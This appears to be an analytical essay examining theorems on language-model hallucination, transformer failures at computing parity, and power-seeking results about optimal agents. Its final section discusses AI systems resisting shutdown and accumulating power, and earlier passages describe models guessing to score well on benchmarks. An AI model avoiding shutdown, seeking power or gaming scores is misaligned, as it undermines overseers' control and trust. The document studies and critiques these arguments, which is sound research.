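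This is a claim about a rate, and it has two quantities we can vary, as Woodward's account requires. But because it is an inequality, we can only use it to predict how the minimum rate would change. If a model with a minimum of 34% hallucinates 60% of the time, lowering the minimum may not change how often it hallucinates.

### Repeating part of the training data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, Miao and Kearns tested whether the actual hallucination rate changes with the share of facts seen only once. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the item before it. Each fact was a row of six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They varied the once-seen share from 0% to 100% by making some facts much more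 common than others. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with that share, from about 0% to about 50%.

For perfectly calibrated models, the theorem would require a rise to nearly 100%. There is no conflict, because miscalibration also rose with the once-seen share, but that means two things changed at once.

Miao and Kearns separated the effect of calibration from that of the share of facts seen only once by keeping the training sample fixed and giving some of its examples extra weight. The extra weight makes a model overconfident about those facts and so less calibrated. In some bigram models, counting about 6% of the examples twice halved the hallucination rate. Counting every example twice returned the rate to its starting point, because a bigram model's probabilities depend only on relative counts. Repeating examples doesn't change the once-seen share, because the theorem counts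 facts in the original sample and treats anything a developer does with the sample as part of the learning method.

They then gave four pretrained language models further training on invented biographies. T5-Small had data with a once-seen share of 27.65%. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy at completing prompts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have continued to improve slowly. The other models did not all respond in the same way:

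| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Less hallucination | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More hallucination | 8–10% less hallucination | Little change |

The theorem applies to every cell of this table. A higher hallucination rate doesn't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum. But the relationship a developer would want to use, that more miscalibration means fewer hallucinations, has a narrow range of invariance, because it breaks down when the timing or the type of model changes. GPT-2 is the type that matters more today, because most chatbots share its basic design. Miao and Kearns suspect that the two designs absorb repeated data differently, but they did not test this.

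The link between hallucination and the once-seen share is more robust. It held across the whole range in the bigram models. In the larger models, less once-seen data also meant less hallucination, but the size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns describe only its direction.

### Two kinds of miscalibration

Two models can be equally miscalibrated and still hallucinate at very different rates. Suppose the once-seen share is still 40% and the small terms are negligible. One model puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements, another puts 70% on them, and each spreads that probability evenly. Both are 30 points away from calibration, so the theorem gives both the same minimum hallucination rate, 10%. But the first model hallucinates about 10% of the time and the second about 70%.

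Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, produced both kinds of miscalibration in one experiment. They rebuilt the bigram set-up with 25,000 possible statements about people, foods and places, of which 2,000 were true, and trained each model on 200 examples. Repeating some examples lowered hallucination modestly and unevenly. They then replaced repetition with random noise added to the models' counts, a standard way to protect private details in training data. Noise also disturbs calibration, but it can shift probability towards combinations that never occurred in training. Hallucination rose steadily as they added more noise.

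They found a similar effect in a real language model, GPT-J, which they trained on Wikipedia articles about recent AI systems. On average, 37.7% of its claims about those topics were correct, compared with 31.6% under the stricter of two privacy settings.

By Woodward's standards, total miscalibration is a poor choice of variable, because two changes that raise it by the same amount can have opposite effects. The total probability a model assigns to unseen statements is a better choice.

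### Hallucination without calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, turned that variable into a premise. A model "innovates" if it gives any probability at all to a statement outside its training data. Let |U| be the number of unseen statements and K the largest number of statements that could be true. Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates also hallucinates, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|:

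1. The model gives some probability to at least one unseen statement. Call it y.
2. All unseen statements have the same chance q of being true, so the expected number of unseen truths is |U| × q.
3. At most K statements are true, so |U| × q is at most K, and q is at most K/|U|.
4. So y is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model gives some probability to a falsehood.

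In the experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, K is 2,000 and at least 24,800 statements are unseen. If the true statements are a random selection, a model that gives probability to just one unseen statement has at least a 92% chance of hallucinating. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because the training data contains only truths and any falsehood is therefore unseen.

This proof does not use calibration, which is not needed to show that hallucination happens at all. A calibrated model does innovate whenever the training data has missed something, but so do most other models. Kalai and Vempala made nearly the same point in 2024. They remarked that any model that gives every string some probability, as language models commonly do, must hallucinate with some probability, and that the rate was therefore what mattered.

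The premises matter much more for the rate. Extend the lunch example to a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, with the once-seen share still at 40%:

| What we know about the model | Minimum hallucination rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It is calibrated, and all five premises hold (Kalai and Vempala) | 39.3% | 99% |
| It innovates (Das and Srivastava) | Above zero | 99.9999% |
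| It puts 40% of its probability on unseen statements (Das and Srivastava) | 39.996% | 99% |
| It is calibrated, but unseen statements may differ in how often they would turn up (Das and Srivastava) | About 0.00004% | 99% |

The second row is only an existence claim. The third is a rate claim, but it takes the rate of innovation as given and doesn't explain why the model innovates so much. The fourth starts from the training data again, but the minimum nearly disappears. (Kalai and Vempala's own version without the equal-frequency premise is even weaker, because its minimum is below zero.) In these proofs, the existence claim doesn't need calibration or the equal-frequency premise, but the link between the training data and the rate depends on both.

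Das and Srivastava also ran two tests. In the first, they trained n-gram models, which choose each word or item from the few before it, on rows of biographical details. The innovation and hallucination rates were identical, since a new combination of name, birthplace and employer is hardly ever true. Das and Srivastava concede that this result "might have been expected beforehand".

In the second test, Das and Srivastava trained six n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured what share of the generated texts were new. A human judge and four language models then decided whether the texts could be reviews. The share judged unable to be reviews closely tracked the share that were new. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a text that couldn't be a review is closer to nonsense than to a plausible falsehood. An n-gram model also has few ways to write something that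 is both new and sensible. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

### Whether innovation explains anything

Under the theorem's premises, producing an unseen statement almost always means producing a false one. In the lunch example, only one unseen statement in a million is true. Innovation therefore nearly restates the conclusion, and the triviality problem returns.

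A developer can measure innovation by comparing a model's output with its training data, without knowing which statements are true. This makes innovation more useful as an explanation of hallucination than a bare restatement would be. But it doesn't explain why the new statements are false. For that, we need the premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

If we drop that premise, a pocket calculator is a counter-model. It correctly gives 4,817 × 263 as 1,266,871, although nobody may have asked for that product before. If we count its answers as statements, it constantly innovates without hallucinating. Whether a system can do this depends on whether it has any means of telling new truths from new falsehoods.

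Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could provide such means. They interpret hallucination as what innovation produces when nothing checks the output for truth. If a model puts 40% of its probability on unseen statements and one in ten of these is true, it hallucinates 36% of the time. With a checker that blocks 95% of the falsehoods and none of the truths, 2.7% of the statements that get through are false and 6.1% are new truths. The system still innovates, and the once-seen share hasn't changed.

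If only one unseen statement in a million were true, the same checker would still cut hallucination from 40% to about 3%, but it would do so by stopping nearly all innovation, because there would be almost no true new statements for it to accept.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) changes the premise. It points out that under Kalai and Vempala's premises, hardly any of a model's probability can fall on new truths, however the model learns. Yet language models have begun to make discoveries. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra.

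Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has between a 20% and a 50% chance of being true, a model that explores the frontier would produce on average between one and four falsehoods for every discovery. Nobody knows the real chances, so in practice the theory predicts that more exploration brings more falsehoods, but not how many per discovery.

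To test the direction, they trained two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training sets were all the same size but differed in the share of examples whose "chemical system" (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the models identified more of the materials added to a public database after the training data ended. The pattern also appeared in a task about editing DNA sequences. When they tested one model on unseen materials from the same period as its training data, hallucinations rose along with discoveries.

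Data with more once-seen systems usually has more variety, which might have caused the rise in discoveries. One experiment therefore held the number of different systems at 5,000 and varied only how many appeared once. Discoveries still rose as more systems appeared once. But when a model was trained on the same data three or five times over, a larger share of once-seen systems worsened calibration and no longer increased discoveries.

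The theorem concerns the share of facts seen only once, while these experiments vary a related quantity, because they deal with chemical systems rather than facts. They still suggest that developers who remove rare facts to reduce hallucination may also lose discoveries.

### A bound for models that answer questions

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to models that answer questions, which is how most people use them, and that can reply "I don't know". It compares producing a correct answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model can judge answers by accepting any to which it gives a high enough probability. Its rate of false answers is then at least about twice its rate of wrong judgements, less a correction for miscalibration. If nothing in the training data distinguishes a person's real birthday from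 the 364 other dates, the model will misjudge many dates and so will also state wrong ones.

Their version needs a much weaker form of calibration. For birthdays, it concerns the whole set of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364. The minimum falls only by the difference between how often the model gives answers in this set and how often they occur in the source of the training data.

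Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and tends to remove this difference. If the two figures differed, the model could predict better by making all those answers slightly more or less likely. This supports the applicability claim for freshly pretrained models, which the earlier theorem had left more open. If such a model has learned from 100 million examples, and 20% of them concern a birthday that appears only once, then it gives false answers at least 18% of the time, apart from any remaining difference, which is also a rate claim.

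Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for these base models. Anyone could build a system that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would not be calibrated. Chatbots have also had further training, which can disturb calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. So the bound can explain where hallucinations come from, but not why they persist in finished products.

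### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain that differently. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. Under these rules, admitting ignorance is never the best policy, however unsure the test-taker is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

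*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds the qualification that guessing on open-ended tests improves a model's expected score only if the model has some information about the answer. On multiple-choice tests, guessing helps even a model that knows nothing, because a random choice is sometimes right.

The mathematics is trivial and gives no rate of hallucination. The interesting part is the empirical claim that developers train and select models for high scores, and that the models keep guessing in ordinary use as a result. This claim fits the differences between current models on AA-Omniscience, which depend largely on how readily each model declines to answer.

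Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in every question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it can expect

0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points.

At 60% it can expect to lose 0.6 points, so it should abstain.

If scoring is a difference-maker, changing the reward during training should change how often models guess. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded models for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. This result supports the explanation but doesn't establish how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from benchmarks.

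Announcing a new rule to an already trained model is different from training it under that rule. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, includes a test of four leading models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that those models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

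Moon ran a similar test on 12 versions of four smaller open models and separated the effect of the scoring rule from that of the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

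This can't be only because the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. In another test, Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

A researcher who introduced the scoring rule and the instruction to abstain in the same prompt would have credited the rule with an effect that came almost entirely from the instruction. Moon's result suggests that stating a threshold in the question won't be enough, at least for models of this size. It doesn't refute the claim that scoring during training encourages guessing, because these models had already finished their training. Teaching the rule directly was only partly successful. When Moon trained one model on examples with four different thresholds, the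 model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often departed from the rule.

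## Transformers and parity, one failure with several theorems

The string 10110 contains an odd number of ones, and 10010 contains an even number. Parity is the task of telling these cases apart. A person can do it for a string of any length by reading from left to right and remembering only whether the count so far is odd. Recurrent neural networks, which also read one symbol at a time, learn it easily and stay accurate on strings longer than those they trained on, but transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, usually don't.

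A transformer works on all the symbols at once. In each layer, units called attention heads give every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network then processes each position separately. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the string.

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained four-layer transformers on strings of eight symbols. There are only 256 such strings, so each appeared about 256 times in the largest training set, which had 65,536 examples. The five networks trained on that set still got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right, while guessing would get about half right.

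In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained transformers of a somewhat different design on lengths from 4 to 30, and some of them did learn parity. So we need to explain why training so often fails, and why success at one length doesn't carry over to longer strings.

### Limits on attention

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two results that seem to explain this. One assumes hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on the single position with the highest score. It is then possible to fix a small share of the symbols, say 10%, so that nearly every head attends only to those. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. Flipping one of the other unfixed symbols changes the right answer but not the output, so the network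 must get some strings wrong.

Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads the weight over all positions. For these transformers, Hahn assumed that the network's operations are smooth, meaning that a small change in input changes the output at most in proportion. Changing one symbol in a string of length n then changes the network's output by at most a constant divided by n. On long strings, the network therefore gives nearly the same output whether the number of ones is odd or even.

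This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, because a network that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% every time is always right. Hahn explains that proving a limit on accuracy for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

The hard-attention theorem does limit accuracy, but real transformers don't use hard attention. Hard attention would also prevent a transformer from telling whether most of the symbols in a string are ones, a task called majority. Yet Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers trained on strings of up to 32 symbols learn majority and still get it right at 256 symbols.

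### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, settled whether soft attention can compute parity by building a two-layer transformer that does. Suppose k of the n symbols are ones:

1. A head in the first layer averages all the symbols with equal weight, which gives k/n.
2. Each position i compares i/n with k/n, and only position k gets a mark.
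3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. Comparing what they pick up shows whether the mark is at an odd position, and so whether k is odd.

The network had perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. It is a counterexample to the claim that transformers can't compute parity, and it violates the premise of hard attention. Hahn's limit on confidence still applies to it. With one natural setting, it gives the right answer a probability of only 50.004% on strings of 100 symbols.

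Chiang and Cholak then showed that a transformer can also violate the smoothness premise. Transformers usually include layer normalization, which divides the numbers at each position by their standard deviation. Programmers add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Without that constant, the division can magnify a tiny difference by any amount, so the network can be arbitrarily confident. Transformers used in practice include the constant, so Hahn's limit on confidence still applies to them.

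But when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same numbers of layers and heads, none learned parity, and many other settings failed too. An inability to represent parity can't explain this, since Chiang and Cholak had already written down parameters that work.

The construction's position code, i/n, requires every position to know the string's length, which is arguably unrealistic. Later constructions remove such unrealistic features. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) uses three layers and position codes that don't depend on the length. The network in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) needs four layers, but it uses ordinary soft attention and no layer normalization. It also works when each position can receive information only from earlier ones, as in most chatbots.

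Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of symbols that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity it is n, because flipping any symbol changes the answer. For a one-layer transformer it can grow only a little faster than the square root of n. Majority stays within that limit, with an average sensitivity of about 8 at length 101, compared with 101 for parity.

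A one-layer transformer fails at parity because it can't represent the function. The failure may have more than one sufficient cause, since training still usually fails when added layers make parity representable.

Altabaa and colleagues cite a proof by London and Kanade which implies that a transformer with fixed numerical precision can't compute parity at every length. This premise is true of real computers, but it also rules out computing majority at every length, and transformers can compute majority at 256 symbols. Nor does it explain a failure at eight symbols, where a network could store the answers to all 256 inputs.

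### Solutions that break easily

In Chiang and Cholak's network, one of the parameters used to compute k/n should be exactly 1. If it is 1.01 and the string contains 100 ones, the mark lands at position 101 and the answer is wrong. With 1,000 ones, even 1.001 is too far off. When Chiang and Cholak varied this parameter, the network's error swung up and down so rapidly that training would have had little chance of finding the right value.

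Hahn and Rofin proved that every transformer that computes parity has a similar weakness. They measure sharpness, the average squared change in a network's output after a small random change to its parameters. Suppose the correct outputs are 1 and −1. If a wide enough network computes parity, its sharpness is close to 1 on sufficiently long strings, even when the parameter changes are tiny. Sharpness would also be 1 if every output fell to 0, halfway between the two answers. The theorem gives no such minimum for majority or for reporting the first symbol.

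The reason starts with Hahn's soft-attention bound, which limits the influence of a single symbol to about 1/n for an input of length n. A network that answers parity confidently must magnify that influence. Layer normalization can do this if it divides by a number very close to zero, but a slight change to the parameters makes the divisor larger and removes most of the magnification.

To test this, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on parity, majority, the first symbol and the average of the symbols, using ten random initializations for each task and input length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For the other tasks, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, the error fell suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

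They discarded runs that didn't succeed, so these measurements describe the solutions training found, not how often it found one. The theorem concerns very long strings and the shape of the error around a solution, and Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that it doesn't directly describe the path training takes. It gives a good reason why parity learned at one length fails at longer ones, because any deviation from an exact solution eventually leads to wrong answers. It only suggests an explanation for the failure at eight symbols. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the theorem comes closest to the right mechanism, because networks that can't fit their training data seem to have a problem with learning.

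*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that, to compute parity, the part of the network that processes each position must approximate a rapidly oscillating function, and that as a result the error curves more steeply around a solution.

### How many parameter settings work

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, asked how likely a transformer with random parameters is to compute parity with a fixed margin of confidence. The probability is zero for long enough strings. Their proof shows that almost every transformer has many long strings for which no single bit flip changes its answer, whereas flipping any bit of a string changes its parity.

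But the same is true of reporting the first symbol, since flipping that symbol always changes the answer. The theorem therefore rules out this task too, yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. So zero probability at random can't explain why parity is so much harder at those lengths.

The theorem also takes effect only for long strings. It guarantees at least N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) insensitive strings of length N, where D is the network's width and L its number of layers. Altabaa and colleagues used networks with a width of 256 and four layers. At that size, the guaranteed number exceeds the total number of strings until N reaches 207, but their networks failed at length 8.

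Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, obtained more informative results by calculating how quickly the share of working parameter settings shrinks as strings get longer. They studied one-layer transformers, trained them on strings of up to 51 symbols, and tested them at about ten times that length:

| Task | Share of settings that work is proportional to | Accuracy on long strings |
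|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | A constant | 100% |
| Majority | 1/(n log n) | 82.6% |
| Report the symbol at a requested position | 1/n³ | 59.6% |
| The same task after a redesign | 1/n | 85.1% |

The last two rows come close to an intervention. Zhu and Chiang identified an error in the attention scores that grew with length. When they changed the network to stop this growth, accuracy rose by 25 points. In one exception, adding a position code to the table's majority network, which had none, made the share of working settings shrink much faster, but accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.5%. For parity, the share is zero once strings are longer than a limit set by the network's width, because these one-layer networks can't represent the task.

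### Writing out the steps

Parity becomes much easier if the network can write down intermediate results. For the string 1011, it can write 1, 1, 0, 1, where each digit is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Each step then depends only on the previous digit and the next symbol.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, and separately Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, proved that such steps increase the range of problems transformers can solve, by an amount that depends on the number of steps. Hahn and Rofin object to explaining the improvement on parity this way, because the mathematical models behind some of these theorems, including Merrill and Sabharwal's, can already compute parity without the steps. With fixed precision, the steps do add computational power on very long strings, but that doesn't explain the benefit on short ones.

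Hahn and Rofin's own explanation is that each step has low sensitivity, however long the string. When they trained a transformer to write out the running answers, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) studied a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the symbols. They proved that gradient descent can take a very large number of updates if only the final answer is graded and the gradients contain small, unfavourable errors. A single update is enough if the parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, are also graded, and the model is given the correct earlier results at each step.

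Their experiments used 64 symbols, with hidden subsets of 8, 16 or 32. They compared four ways of training a one-layer transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output:

| What training grades | Help with earlier steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | None | Learned nothing |
| Every step | None | Steps improved, but the final answer didn't |
| Every step | Correct earlier results supplied | Learned the task |
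| Every step | A filter that blocks uninformative earlier steps | Learned the task |

The networks in the first and third rows both produced a full chain of intermediate values and ran the same number of times, so they could carry out the same computation. Only the feedback during training differed. This is strong evidence that intermediate steps can help learning without adding computing power.

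Kim and Suzuki's proof is weaker evidence about ordinary parity because it depends on the learner not knowing which subset of the symbols counts. If 32 symbols out of 64 count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. In ordinary parity every symbol counts, so the learner has no subset to find.

Large language models also do better with intermediate steps. Altabaa and colleagues tested five of them without reasoning, and none could reliably compute parity for 128 symbols. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of their tasks at that length, and parity wasn't among the exceptions they list. They count a yes-or-no task in which guessing gets half right as solved if accuracy is at least 95%.

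### Representing, learning and generalizing

Whether a transformer can represent a task, whether training finds a solution, and whether that solution works on longer strings are separate questions. Altabaa and colleagues' results for small transformers show how the answers can come apart:

| Task | Can a transformer represent it? | Does training succeed? | Does it work on longer strings? |
|---|---|---|---|
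| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching brackets nested up to four deep | Yes | Yes | Only to a limited extent |
| Parity | Yes, with at least two layers | No | No |

A theorem about one column may imply nothing about the others. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), for example, proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on every string up to a certain length also agree on all longer strings. So if one such transformer can represent a task, another trained to perfect accuracy on all strings up to that length will be correct at every length. For parity, training rarely reaches perfect accuracy on those shorter strings.

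Correct predictions don't settle which explanation is right either. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do. The most successful, C-RASP, treats attention as a way of counting symbols, and it correctly predicted whether training would succeed on 16 of 19 tasks. One of the 16 was parity, where it predicted failure because C-RASP can't express parity. But although every C-RASP program can be turned into a transformer, some transformers can compute things that C-RASP can't express, including parity, so the limits of C-RASP don't explain why training failed.

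### What Hahn's results still explain

The best case for Hahn's soft-attention bound comes from a different task, reporting the first symbol of a string. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on this task and tested them on strings of 1,000 symbols. Those trained on strings of ten symbols did hardly better than guessing.

The cause appears to be the dilution of attention that the bound describes. Suppose an attention head scores the first position 5 and every other position 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the first position gets 94% of the weight when there are 10 positions but only 13% when there are 1,000. Together, the other symbols can then outweigh it.

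To remedy this, Chiang and Cholak multiplied the scores by the logarithm of the string's length. A score of 2 then gives the first position 92% of the weight among 10 positions and 99.9% among 1,000. With this change, networks got every test string right at every training length Chiang and Cholak tried. It also improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when the training sentences were short and the test sentences long, raising a standard measure of quality from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the lengths matched.

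Dilution therefore makes a difference to whether transformers fail on longer inputs, although Chiang and Cholak point out that these failures don't follow logically from Hahn's bound. For parity, the bound contributes indirectly, by explaining why a confident solution has to magnify the influence of each symbol, which makes the solution fragile. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that rescaling the scores, at least in the first layer, doesn't remove that fragility.

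## Power-seeking theorems and the premise about typical goals

A well-known group of AI safety theorems depends on a premise about the goals of trained systems. Finding out what goal a trained system has, or whether it has one at all, is much harder than checking whether a transformer computes parity, which anyone can do by comparing its answers with the right ones.

The theorems grew out of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argued that certain means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with a wide range of goals, so intelligent agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. If so, an AI system might resist shutdown even though nobody made survival one of its goals.

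### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this thesis. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They proved that in certain environments, optimal policies for most reward functions keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

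Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or enter a corridor that leads to a kitchen, an attic and a garden, and settle in any of the three. Its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so only where it ends up matters. The rewards 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and staying on is better in the other 18.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Here is one assignment that favours shutdown, with three others made from it:

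| | Shutdown | Kitchen | Attic | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | Shut down |
| Swap with the kitchen | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap with the attic | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| Swap with the garden | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Stay on |

Every assignment that favours shutdown produces three that favour staying on, and none of these three is produced by any other assignment that favours shutdown. So at least three times as many assignments favour staying on as favour shutdown.

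The argument relies on several premises:

- The robot's policy is optimal.
- The robot is patient. If it cared only about the next step, it would compare shutdown with the corridor, and each would have the higher reward in half of all assignments.
- The environment has the right symmetry, meaning that the options after staying on include a copy of the options after shutting down. If the robot could shut down in five different places, each with its own reward, five-eighths of the assignments would favour shutdown.
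- "Most" refers to a count in which every permutation of the rewards has equal weight.

### Power over what

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average reward, over many reward functions, that an optimal agent could earn from it. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, because the best of three such numbers averages 3/4.

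Power here means the ability to achieve goals, which need not involve control over people. Turner and colleagues say their results also suggest that a robot will usually avoid breaking a vase right away, because breaking it leaves fewer options. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower others.

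Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger premise, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that wants to save the whales may likewise seek a better position from which to save them, but the theorem can't establish that it will accept terrible side effects, because that depends on what else it values.

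### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't need the first premise, that the system is optimal, which real systems rarely are. The paper replaces optimality with retargetability, which means that changing some input to a decision procedure, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n distinct permuted versions that lead to staying on, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown.

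In the example with four outcomes, several very different ways of deciding give a similar result:

| How the robot decides | Assignments in which it is more likely to stay on than to shut down |
|---|---|
| It picks the highest reward | 18 of 24 |
| It picks the lowest reward | 18 of 24 |
| It picks one of the four outcomes at random | 24 of 24 |
| It always shuts down | 0 of 24 |

So the result doesn't depend on optimality, but it does need some premise about redirection, as the counter-model in the last row shows. The procedure in that row, of a kind Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", behaves the same way whatever the rewards are.

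They suggest that better training methods will be more retargetable. One of their examples is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so its designers can't redirect it to another room by changing the reward. An algorithm that explores more widely can learn to fetch a sword from elsewhere if the designers reward the sword more than the key in the first room. A useful training method has to work for many tasks, which makes it retargetable in this sense.

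But we can't infer much about where people will direct a system from the fact that they can redirect it. Hardly any of the addresses a taxi can go to are at the airport, but that doesn't mean taxis hardly ever go there. To estimate how often they do, we need to know where passengers ask to go, and the theorem includes no comparable information about goals.

### Whether training resembles the count

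Turner and colleagues were aware of this gap. They point out in a footnote that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, and they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

The weights can reverse the result. Suppose training is 27 times as likely to produce each of the six assignments that favour shutdown as each of the other 18. The robot then accepts shutdown 90% of the time, although three-quarters of the assignments still favour staying on.

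Turner, the theorems' lead author, had become one of their critics by 2024, describing both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). One of Turner's objections is that reward, in modern reinforcement learning, mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained network doesn't necessarily try to obtain reward, so counting reward functions may not amount to counting goals.

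Turner also objects that counting possibilities is a poor way to predict what training will produce. He draws on an argument by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about whether training will produce models that secretly plan to gain power. They compare the claim that it will with an old worry that large networks would memorise their training data and learn nothing general.

There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, with 199 possible sums. If a network trains on half the pairs, 199⁵⁰⁰⁰ different functions fit its training data perfectly, and a typical one gets only about 0.5% of the remaining sums right. If we went by counting functions, we would expect networks to fail on new sums, but they generalized in an experiment on four-digit addition that Belrose and Pope cite.

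This is a strong objection to treating "most functions" as a prediction, but it doesn't show that trained systems will have harmless goals. In Turner's view, a better argument would estimate how much of the space of network parameters leads to each kind of behaviour, since some functions have many more implementations than others. Zhu and Chiang made such estimates for simple tasks like majority, but nobody knows how to make them for a large model's goals. Even an estimate for a large model might not be enough, because training doesn't choose parameters uniformly at random.

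Turner also limits the criticism to models that developers pretrain and then lightly adjust with human feedback. It doesn't extend to systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a reader asked about very long reinforcement learning on tasks with measurable outcomes, Turner agreed that it could be dangerous. This exception matters because developers now train many models to work as agents.

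### What counts as one outcome

Thorstad also challenges the count by imagining that engineers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 12 states and the robot's alternatives are still the kitchen, the attic and the garden, 12 of every 15 assignments favour Dreamland. By the theorem's reasoning, most robots would now choose to enter Dreamland.

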